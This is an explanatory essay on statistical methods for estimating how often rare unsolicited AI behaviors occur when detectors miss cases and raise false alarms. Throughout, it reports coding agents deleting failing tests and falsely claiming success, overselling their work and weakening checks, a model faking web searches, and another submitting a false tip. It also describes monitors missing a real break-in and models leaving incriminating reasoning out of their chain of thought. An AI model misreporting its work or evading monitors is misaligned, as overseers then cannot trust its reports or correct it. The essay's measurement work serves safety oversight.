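# Estimating how often rare AI behaviors occur when detectors miss cases and raise false alarms

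## What is being counted, and how detectors err

AI models in public use sometimes do things that nobody asked for. The companies that run them, and some outside researchers, search stored records of the models' work for this behavior. They mostly use automatic tools, because the records contain millions of conversations, too many for people to read. These tools miss some cases and flag some conversations in which the behavior didn't occur. Estimating how often something happens from an imperfect test is an old problem in medicine and ecology, and it is hardest when the thing is rare.

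Unsolicited behavior is something a model does that neither the user nor the operator (the business that set the model up for its users) asked for. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from real use. A coding agent, a model that writes and runs software over many steps with little supervision, had to update a set of tests. When one test failed, the agent deleted it and then reported to the user "Integration Tests Converted ✅".

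Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI found another case in ChatGPT traffic, which they call "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Beginning with GPT-5.1, the model sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. A third case occurred during a test on July 18, 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. It submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action.

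Deciding whether anybody "asked for" an action takes some judgment. The user who wanted tests converted clearly did not want one deleted. The Philadelphia case is less clear, because the instruction was broad enough to cover filling in forms, but hardly broad enough to cover making a false report about a killing. Any count of unsolicited behavior depends on a written rule for such cases, and two careful teams with different rules will get different counts from the same records.

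### How often, per what?

The rate of a behavior depends on the unit being counted. Suppose 50 people use a coding agent for 500 tasks, spread over 2,000 sessions, and the agent sends 40,000 messages. It makes a false claim in 30 of those messages, which come from 10 sessions, 5 tasks and 2 people. The rate is then 0.075% of messages, 0.5% of sessions, 1% of tasks or 4% of users. All four figures are correct, and the largest is more than fifty times the smallest.

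Published work shows similar gaps. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied a simulated market in which AI agents emailed one another. A classifier labeled 12.58% of 2,583 emails as misaligned. Even after the researchers excluded false factual claims, the most common type, misaligned emails appeared in 17 of the 20 simulation runs. Readers would get quite different impressions of those agents depending on whether they saw the share of emails or the share of runs.

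Converting one rate into another also requires knowing how the events cluster. Williams and colleagues report that calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 occurred in real traffic at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns (a turn is one reply by the model). If every conversation had ten replies and the behavior occurred independently in each, about 350 conversations in 100,000 would contain it. If a model that does it once tends to do it again in the same conversation, the number is lower, possibly by a lot. Events can also cluster by user. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of one behavior, so a rate per user would look very different from a rate per session.

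The default unit from here on is the session, meaning one conversation or one agent run. It suits unsolicited behavior because the evidence is often scattered across a session. For example, deleting a test may be reasonable, and the words "tests converted" are unremarkable by themselves, so a reader has to see both to recognize the misbehavior. The prevalence of a behavior is the true share of units in which it occurs, whether or not anyone notices.

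### From event to statistic

Before a deleted test contributes to a published percentage, the AI must delete it, a log must record the deletion, a sample must include it, a detector must flag it, and a reviewer must confirm it. Each step can add its own error.

It is hard to define what counts as an occurrence. Some sessions are borderline under any rule, and a judge who reviewed one of them repeatedly would say it contains the behavior about half the time. Every quantity in this section assumes that a session either contains the behavior or does not, and borderline sessions fit that assumption poorly, regardless of the detector.

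Logging adds omissions, because ordinary recording software loses entries even when nobody tampers with it. Engineers have good methods for showing that nobody altered a log after the fact, but an entry that was never written leaves no gap (Theodoro, 2026, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*). A log can also be too coarse. In one of Theodoro's experiments, an agent ran 86% of its actions through a tool that executes many operations at once, and the logs held only one entry for each batch.

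Other traffic exists in full, but the analyst cannot access it. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from outside developers' software and any conversation with a file attached. They say their estimates best represent this filtered traffic. Coverage is the share of all traffic that is logged and available to the detector. Low coverage does not bias an estimate if the missing traffic resembles the rest, but a customer's automated workflow may well differ from a chat.

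Estimates based on a sample vary by chance. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaving coding agents, ran its classifiers on 10% of daily production traffic, about 8,000 agent runs. That is enough to estimate how often a common fault occurs. But if a behavior occurs once in 1,000 runs, a random sample of 8,000 would contain 8 cases on average and typically between 3 and 14, so the estimate could double or halve from one day to the next with no change in the model.

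Non-random selection is a worse problem, because a larger sample does not fix it. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of test runs that it believed might have had internet access, looking for cases where its models had broken into real outside systems. It found three incidents. The search had missed another set of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

Flagging adds both false alarms and misses. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, which a Claude model then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Those incidents comprised seven runs, so nearly all of the broad scan's 9.2 million flags were false alarms for incidents of that severity. When Anthropic tested a newer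 set of monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that it was acting inside a simulation.

Confirmation depends on reviewers, and people judge differently when real cases are scarce, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In visual search, people who seldom see a target miss more of the targets that do appear. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that pooling several reviewers' labels may not cancel this error, which makes sense if scarcity biases them all in the same direction. Reviewers also usually see only what the detector flagged, so they can reject false alarms but cannot recover the cases it missed.

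### A detector in numbers

A detector labels each unit as showing the behavior or not. It can be a classifier (a program trained to sort items into categories), a language model acting as a judge, or a human reviewer. Two probabilities describe its errors. Sensitivity is the probability that the detector flags a unit in which the behavior occurred. Specificity is the probability that it does not flag a unit in which the behavior did not occur. The false alarm rate is one minus the specificity.

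Take 1,000,000 sessions, of which 1,000 show the behavior, and a detector with sensitivity 0.6 and specificity 0.999.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Behavior occurred | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Behavior did not occur | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,599 | 998,401 | 1,000,000 |

The detector catches 600 of the 1,000 real cases. It also flags one in a thousand of the 999,000 sessions without the behavior, which makes 999 false alarms. The flagged rate, meaning the share of units that a detector flags before any correction, is therefore 1,599 in a million, or 0.16%, while the true prevalence is 0.1%. Only 600 of the 1,599 flags, or 37.5%, are correct.

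Overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure here. This detector labels 99.86% of sessions correctly, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

Most of the flags are false because sessions without the behavior outnumber sessions with it by 999 to 1, so even a small false alarm rate produces more false flags than real ones. This is called the base-rate effect. Kucharski's *Small hallucinations, big problems* works through a harsher example, in which language models search news reports for a 1-in-1,000 event. With a 1% chance of error in either direction, about ten flags in eleven are false alarms. The detector in the table has a false alarm rate ten times lower, and most of its flags are still wrong. Better sensitivity would not help much, because half of the flags would still be false even if the detector caught all 1,000 real cases. Cutting the false alarm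 rate to one in 10,000 would help far more, raising the share of flags that are real to about 86%.

Precision, the share of flags that are real, therefore depends on both the detector and the traffic, so a value measured where misbehavior is common doesn't apply where it is rare. *Wink* required a precision of at least 80% from its classifiers and found misbehavior in about 29% of agent runs. If 29% of sessions contained misbehavior, 99.6% of the flags from the detector in the table would be real, compared with 37.5% when the behavior is rare.

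The base rate also distorts trends. Suppose a new version of the model shows the behavior in 100 sessions per million, down from 1,000 in the old version. Per million sessions, the detector now flags 60 real cases and raises about 1,000 false alarms. The behavior has fallen by 90%, but the flagged rate has fallen by only a third, from 0.16% to 0.106%. Because false alarms alone make up about 0.1%, no improvement in the model will take the flagged rate much below that.

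A very low flagged rate limits how high the detector's false alarm rate can be. Williams and colleagues report flagged rates, which they describe as outputs of fixed measuring procedures that "may be imperfect". At specificity 0.999, false alarms alone would produce about 100 flags per 100,000 turns. The reported rate for calculator hacking is 35.2 per 100,000, so that grader's false alarm rate on that traffic cannot have been much above 0.035%. This figure alone does not show how many of the 35 flags were real or how many cases the grader missed.

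### When the search finds nothing

When a search finds no cases, the prevalence may still be above zero, and a simple rule gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n when n is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If none of n patients has had the complication and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 3/n.

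Observing no events in 1,000,000 sessions thus puts the upper bound on the rate near 3 per million. For the worst behaviors, that may not be low enough, because a heavily used model handles a great many sessions. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million conversations.

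The rule holds only if every event would have been seen. Surgeons can hardly overlook a death during an operation, but if an AI deleted a test in three sessions, a detector with sensitivity 0.6 would miss all three about 6% of the time. The bound 3/n then applies only to the rate of events the detector would have caught, and the true rate could be higher. The rule also assumes that sessions are independent, which is doubtful, since a thousand sessions from one customer's automated workflow are closer to one trial repeated than to a thousand separate ones. And with a specificity of 0.999, a million sessions would produce about a thousand flags even if the behavior never occurred, so reporting "no events" requires that reviewers examined all of those flags and were right to reject every one.

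There are three competing approaches to getting a rate from flags. The simplest is to publish the uncorrected flag rate from a fixed detector and state that it counts flags. The second is to measure the detector's sensitivity and specificity on sessions where people have established whether the behavior occurred, then use both to correct the count. The third is to search the same units several times and estimate the chance of detection from the pattern of hits and misses, as ecologists do with occupancy models for animals that are often missed when present.

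## The case for reporting what a fixed detector finds

Reporting a fixed detector's flagged rate without correction takes the least work of the three approaches. Its supporters argue that most decisions depend on comparisons, such as whether a new model misbehaves more than the old one or whether last month's fix worked. If the detector makes the same errors every time, a comparison may be sound even though each rate is inaccurate.

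Correcting a detector's counts for its errors takes far more work than reporting them as they are. To learn how many cases the detector misses, someone has to find real cases without using it. If one session in 1,000 contains the behavior, a person would have to read about 100,000 random sessions to find 100 cases. Reporting a frozen detector's counts doesn't require this search, and running the detector again next month takes only computing time. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a one-time infrastructure cost, after which the company can reuse its graders (language models that act as detectors).

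Using a fixed detector also lets a company test its forecasts. Before release, the company can predict how often the detector will flag a new model, then run the same detector on real traffic and publish both rates. In a forum post, Williams and colleagues wrote that "safety evals should be forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses". They tested the idea on OpenAI's models.

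### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation starts from real conversations between users and a model already in service. The researchers pick user messages at random and cut each conversation off after that message. The new model then writes the next reply. A separate grader for each type of misbehavior labels the reply, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real replies.

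Ordinary safety tests are a poor guide to how often a behavior occurs because testers choose difficult prompts. Models can also recognize these tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests as tests. It gave that label to 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of traffic simulated by replaying conversations, so the simulated traffic looked about as natural as the real traffic.

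The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven of the 20 categories it tracked concern harmful content, which users often request, so many of those cases are not unsolicited in the sense used here. The other nine include inventing facts, misreporting what a tool returned and claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. All rates are per turn, not per session.

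For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until April 21, so the team made both sets of forecasts without seeing the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

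The simulation's best result was in predicting whether the rate of a category of harmful content would rise or fall from one model to the next. Among categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right in 12 of 13 cases. A baseline built from OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that earlier models had failed on, was right in 7 of 13.

That gap is encouraging, but the sample is small, and only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one model with blind forecasts. The simulation got all four right. Three of the baseline's six errors were for extremist content, where no model failed in the tests and the baseline therefore predicted no change. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the baseline 16.

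The forecast rates also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones, on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some behaviors are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any method that gets this rough ordering right will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

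The team had registered a test comparing the simulation with a forecast based on that assumption, and the simulation did not pass. It did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score measures how surprising the real counts would be under each forecast, which gives common behaviors the most weight.

| Flags per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
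|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false reports about tools would triple, which no one could have guessed from the old rate. It also predicted that invented facts would become half as common, but they became more common. These two results almost cancel out in the scoring.

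The largest error was in the forecast for calculator hacking, the fake web search described earlier. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and got the direction of change wrong. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Many of the same errors appeared when they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which removed any mismatch in the model or the conversations. They estimate that a perfect copy of the real environment would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold.

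They also point out that the simulation beat the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Those categories matter most, but nobody knows which ones they are until after release, so a company looking at 20 forecasts beforehand can't tell which to use instead of last year's rates.

OpenAI reports a modest median error of 1.5-fold across its forecasts, but the worst errors are roughly ten times larger. It does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, though Williams and colleagues suggest that oversampling risky conversations could help. They also tried replaying public chat data, but the results were less accurate.

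### One grader on both sides

The same graders produced the forecasts and the outcomes. A grader that misses nine cases in ten will miss them in both the simulated and the real replies, so the forecast can still match the outcome perfectly. A grader that flagged harmless replies containing some common phrase could also score well, provided the new model used the phrase as often in simulation as in real use. Agreement between the forecast and the outcome is evidence that the simulation resembles real use, but not that the flagged replies were misbehavior.

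Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate graders. They reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. They do not report the graders' sensitivity or specificity in the study, so the true rates of the flagged behaviors remain unknown.

Reporting what a fixed detector finds may be acceptable for someone who only wants to compare models. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy will still show whether its owner has lost weight. A detector's errors may or may not cancel in the same way when two models are compared.

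### Do constant errors cancel?

They cancel only in part, even when they are perfectly constant. Write π for the prevalence, Se for the sensitivity and Sp for the specificity. The flagged rate f is then

f = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π).

The first term is the real cases that the detector catches, and the second is its false alarms. Without false alarms, the flagged rate would be Se × π, and if Se were the same for two models, it would cancel in the ratio of their flagged rates. If one model's true rate were double the other's, its flagged rate would also be double, even if the detector caught only a fifth of cases.

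False alarms can make a change in prevalence look smaller than it is, as in the earlier example, where a 90% fall in the behavior lowered the flagged rate by only a third. The table shows the same detector's flags when the prevalence doubles, first with sensitivity still at 0.6 and then with lower sensitivity.

| Per million sessions | Real cases flagged | False alarms | All flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
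| Prevalence 0.1% | 600 | 999 | 1,599 |
| Prevalence 0.2% | 1,200 | 998 | 2,198 |
| Prevalence 0.2%, sensitivity down to 0.3 | 600 | 998 | 1,598 |

With the same detector, doubling the behavior multiplies the flagged rate by only 1.37, an effect statisticians call attenuation. Subtracting one rate from the other, instead of dividing, removes nearly all the false alarms but no longer cancels the misses, so 1,000 additional cases produce only 599 additional flags.

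The percentage rise in flags is roughly the true percentage rise in the behavior multiplied by the detector's precision before the rise. Precision here was 37.5%, so a 100% rise in the behavior raises flags by about 37%. A team can therefore judge how much its flag counts understate changes in the behavior by having people check a random sample of flags, without knowing anything about the cases the detector missed.

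The rule can be applied to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, but cautioned that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors. If half the flags for GPT-5.5 were false alarms and the false alarm rate stayed the same, the true rise would be about 80%.

A fixed detector can still show whether misbehavior is rising or falling. If it flags real cases at a higher rate than innocent ones, and both rates stay constant, more misbehavior produces more flags, apart from sampling noise. I would base the case for a fixed detector on this, but constant rates are a strong assumption.

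### Errors that change with the model

In the last row of the table, the condition fails. The behavior is twice as common, but the detector catches 30% of cases instead of 60%, so the flagged rate does not change. Freezing the detector does not prevent this, because sensitivity also depends on the model being observed. For example, a model that openly explains its misbehavior is easier to catch than one that does not.

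OpenAI's comparison of two recent models raises this doubt. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' work and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra continue each one. Using the same tasks for both models removes differences in what users ask for. A monitor then rated the severity of each result from 0 to 4. It rated 73 of Sol's results and 34 of Astra's at 3 or more, which covers acts such as deleting cloud data without approval.

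A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. But the monitor looks for misbehavior in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before acting, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the two models misbehaved equally often and all the flags were correct, the monitor would have to be less than half as sensitive to Astra's misbehavior as to Sol's. That would be a large drop, and OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. False alarms could also hide part of the improvement. If 20 flags in each group were false, Astra would have 14 real ones and Sol 53, a fall of 74% instead of 53%. Astra probably does misbehave less on these tasks, but the true reduction could be smaller or larger than 53%.

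False alarm rates can also differ between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported a higher flagged rate for invented facts for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4. The company suspected that its software for removing personal details from conversations was causing false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other. The apparent deterioration might therefore have come from that software.

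Keeping the procedure fixed is also hard, because the people who run it keep finding ways to improve it. By the time of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real traffic, so the card did not include a scorecard for GPT-5.5. One remedy is to run the old and new versions of the procedure side by side for a while, so that nobody mistakes a change in the procedure for a change in the model.

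Comparing months is also difficult because traffic changes. Williams and colleagues found that flagged rates often varied more within one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. A difference between two months' rates is weak evidence about a new model unless it exceeds the usual variation under the old one.

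### A detector built to avoid false alarms

A team that plans to publish uncorrected rates has good reason to focus on removing false alarms, because they cause attenuation. Zhang, working with the AI research group Transluce, did this in the August 2026 study of coding agents that included the earlier example of the deleted test. The study covers about 8,600 real sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. It measures "overselling", in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and "monitor evasion", in which the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission.

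The detector was Claude Opus 5 with a long written rubric. For each session, it decided whether the behavior was present, whether that was a close call, and whether the case was severe, meaning either blatant or seriously harmful. Zhang tried the rubric on 100 random sessions, read cases marked severe and rewrote the rules. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against the verdict in every severe case and decided whether to overturn it. The team reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again. The rubric also included a rule to resolve doubts about severity in the agent's favor.

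The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. These are the study's headline figures, and they exclude Transluce's own sessions, where the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. Across all 8,600 sessions, the rate for each behavior was about 1.1%. Counting milder cases as well, the judge found overselling in 34.7% of public sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's.

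The care taken over false alarms was justified, because at a flagged rate of 2%, a false alarm rate of just 1% would account for about half the flags. But every safeguard here reduces false alarms, not missed cases. The second model could remove severe labels but not add them, and nobody gave the sessions without a severe label a comparable second check.

Zhang does not estimate the judge's miss rate but describes cases that were hard to catch. "Lying by omission", such as calling a change ready to merge without mentioning that the required reviews never ran, was harder to spot than active misbehavior because the judge had to check the whole session for something missing. The team decided not to measure laziness for similar reasons. It also counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone could prove it, and transcripts often did not show how much a skipped test mattered, so the severe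 rates are best read as low estimates. If the judge raised no false alarms and caught 60% of severe evasion, the true rate in the public sessions would be 3.2%. If it caught only 30%, the true rate would be 6.3%.

The study also shows that using a fixed detector is not enough to compare models when their traffic differs. The same judge flagged overselling in 34.5% of public sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and 17.4% of those with Claude Opus 4.7, but there were only 46 sessions with the newer model, and people had used the two models for different tasks. Zhang warns against comparing models on these figures and recommends replaying the same tasks with each one, as OpenAI did with Sol and Astra.

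### A limit on behaviors nobody has named

A fixed set of graders finds only the behaviors it was written to detect. To look for others, Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit that searched GPT-5.4's real traffic for new types of misalignment and found none. They had worked out beforehand how common a new type could be and still escape the audit, which gives a more demanding version of the rule of three.

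The team assumed that the audit would always discover a type that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new types. They wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any of them, which allows 0.5% for each type if the risk is divided equally. A type has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times when its expected count is about 20. In a sample of roughly 700,000 turns, that is a rate of 2.86 per 100,000, and the team concluded that no new type was that common.

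For a single behavior that never appeared in the same sample, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.43 per 100,000. OpenAI's limit is higher because it allows for several types and up to nine appearances of each. The analysis is careful within its assumptions, but its weak point is assuming that the audit never overlooks a type that appears ten times.

Suppose instead that the audit notices each occurrence with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and that it still takes ten noticed occurrences to establish a new type. The expected number of noticed occurrences must be 20, which requires an expected 100 real ones. The limit rises fivefold, to 14.3 per 100,000. If a single noticed occurrence were enough, about 26.5 expected occurrences would suffice, and the limit would be 3.8 per 100,000. The effect of imperfect detection therefore depends heavily on whether the auditors treat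 the first case they notice as enough to establish a new type.

There is little direct evidence of how sensitive the audit is. The researchers ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have caught calculator hacking before release. They call this evidence limited because it rests on one fairly common behavior. OpenAI reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the study, so it was an easy case for the audit.

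Tests of a different OpenAI monitor, which watches the company's internal coding agents, suggest how detection worsens when a behavior is unfamiliar. On 21 real transcripts that staff had rated at severity 3, the monitor gave that rating or higher 97.6% of the time, according to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%. The company then removed each known category of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions in turn, to simulate a type nobody had anticipated. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3. Human reviewers at the time mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would probably not have seen most of these.

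The fivefold calculation also assumes that the audit's misses are independent, so that the audit will eventually catch a behavior if it occurs enough times. But some misses are systematic: Anthropic's monitors, which misclassified a real break-in as a simulated one, might well have made the same mistake in a hundred similar cases. If an audit misclassifies every instance of a behavior as harmless, a larger sample will not reveal it, and finding nothing puts no limit on how common it is.

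## The case for correcting the count with measured error rates

Flag counts can show whether a behavior is becoming more common, but some decisions depend on how common it is. A team deciding whether to delay a release because the model deletes tests needs to know whether this happens in one session in 500 or one in 5,000. If the team knows how often its detector errs, it can estimate the prevalence from the flagged rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard method in 1978, for medical screening tests. Researchers now use it on language models that judge other models' output.

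### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The flagged rate f is the sum of the real cases caught and the false alarms, Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π). Multiplying this out and collecting the terms that contain the prevalence π gives

f = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × π.

The detector flags a share 1 − Sp of sessions even if the behavior never occurs, and the flagged rate rises from there in a straight line as the behavior becomes more common. To recover the prevalence, subtract the starting level and divide by the slope:

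π = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the million-session example, the flagged rate was 0.001599, the sensitivity was 0.6, and the specificity was 0.999. The numerator is 0.000599 and the denominator is 0.599, so the estimate is 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the true prevalence.

Now suppose the team believes the specificity is 0.998. The numerator becomes 0.001599 − 0.002, and the estimated prevalence is −0.067%. An error of only 0.001 in the specificity has produced an impossible estimate. The inputs are inconsistent, because a detector that wrongly flags 0.2% of innocent sessions would hardly ever flag only 0.16% of all sessions. If the team replaces the negative estimate with zero, that zero is not evidence that the behavior is absent.

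A medical example from Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, shows that a corrected estimate can depend heavily on a few labels. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969, and correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%. But the validation study included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and below zero if two had.

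Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four language models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, then used one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge whether each recommendation was in the catalog. The human-labeled sample for films included only three titles missing from the catalog. Three of the four corrected rates of invented films were negative, and Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result.

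### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose a team runs the detector on n sessions and measures its errors on m₁ labeled sessions with the behavior and m₀ without it. The variance of the estimate is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

The three terms in the numerator come from chance variation in the flags, the measured sensitivity and the measured specificity. For a rare behavior, π² is close to 0 and (1 − π)² is close to 1, so uncertainty about sensitivity has almost no effect, while uncertainty about specificity has nearly its full effect. The table applies the formula to the million-session example, with 100 labeled real cases and 10,000 labeled innocent sessions.

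| Source of uncertainty | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Flags in 1,000,000 sessions | 0.007 |
| Sensitivity, from 100 real cases | 0.008 |
| Specificity, from 10,000 innocent sessions | 0.053 |
| All three combined | 0.054 |

The estimate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.21%. Running the detector on ten million more sessions would barely narrow that interval. Reducing the uncertainty from specificity to 0.01 percentage points would take about 280,000 labeled sessions without the behavior. It would be much less work to have people read the 1,599 flagged sessions and count the false alarms.

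The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags real cases and sessions without the behavior at the same rate, which makes its flags useless for estimating prevalence. Any error in the numerator is divided by J. When specificity is close to 1, J is about equal to the sensitivity, so errors are multiplied by about 1.7 for a detector that catches 60% of cases and by more than five for one that catches 18%.

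Rogan and Gladen's confidence interval relies on a normal approximation and performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. In 2014, Lang and Reiczigel proposed a better interval, which first adds one correct and one incorrect result to each labeled group. Without this step, a detector that made no mistakes on 50 innocent sessions would appear to have a specificity of exactly 1, with no uncertainty. Another option is to resample the data many times and measure how much the estimate varies. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, does this for its corrected rates. It also resamples the human-labeled answers, so the intervals include uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

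### How wrong is an uncorrected rate?

Subtracting the prevalence from the flagged rate, then dividing by the prevalence, gives the relative bias of an uncorrected count:

relative bias = (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)/π − (1 − Se).

Misses account for the second term, which can never lower the count by more than 100%. False alarms account for the first, which grows without limit as the behavior becomes rarer. With the same detector as before, the bias changes sign:

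| Prevalence | Flagged rate | Relative bias |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 6.09% | −39% |
| 1% | 0.70% | −30% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | +60% |
| 0.01% | 0.106% | +960% |

At a prevalence of about 0.25%, the two errors cancel and the uncorrected rate is right by luck.

Pinterest uses this reasoning to decide when to correct. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, which uses a language model to label content and estimates the daily share of views that went to content that broke the site's rules. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen formula when the false alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the model's bias relative to human labels approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. In the million-session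 example, the false alarm rate is about 63% of the flagged rate, far above the one-tenth threshold.

False alarms also outnumbered missed cases in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), where a language model searched 2,977 UK police incident logs for signs of four kinds of vulnerability. Correcting its labels with human reviews lowered the estimated rates of all four.

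### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023. It does not require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The analyst averages the judge's labels over all sessions, has people label a random subset, and adds the average difference in that subset (human label minus judge's label). If 1 means the behavior occurred and 0 means it did not, each miss adds one to the total difference and each false alarm subtracts one.

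A random subset of 2,000 sessions from the example would contain two real cases on average. The judge would miss 0.8 of them and raise two false alarms, so the true rate minus the flagged rate would average −1.2/2,000, or −0.06%. Adding that to the flagged rate of 0.16% gives the true rate of 0.1%.

The method is right on average, but with only two cases expected per subset, about one subset in seven would contain none. The correction also depends on a handful of misses and false alarms, so it can be noisier than an estimate that ignores the judge.

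PPI++, a refinement of this method, deals with this by giving the judge's labels a weight, λ. It starts from the rate in the human-labeled subset and adds λ times the difference between the judge's rate over all sessions and its rate in the subset. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. In this example the best weight is about 0.37, almost exactly the detector's precision, so a flag counts as roughly 0.37 of a real case.

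Standard large-sample formulas, which are rough with so few positives, give these results for 2,000 random labels and a million judged sessions:

| Method | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Human labels alone | 0.071 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.084 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.062 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.13 |

The true prevalence is 0.1%, so each of these 95% intervals would typically include zero. PPI++ does best, but having the judge read a million sessions improves the estimate only as much as about 580 more human labels would. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 percentage points would take roughly 77,000 random labels, unless the analyst samples suspicious sessions more heavily and reweights the results.

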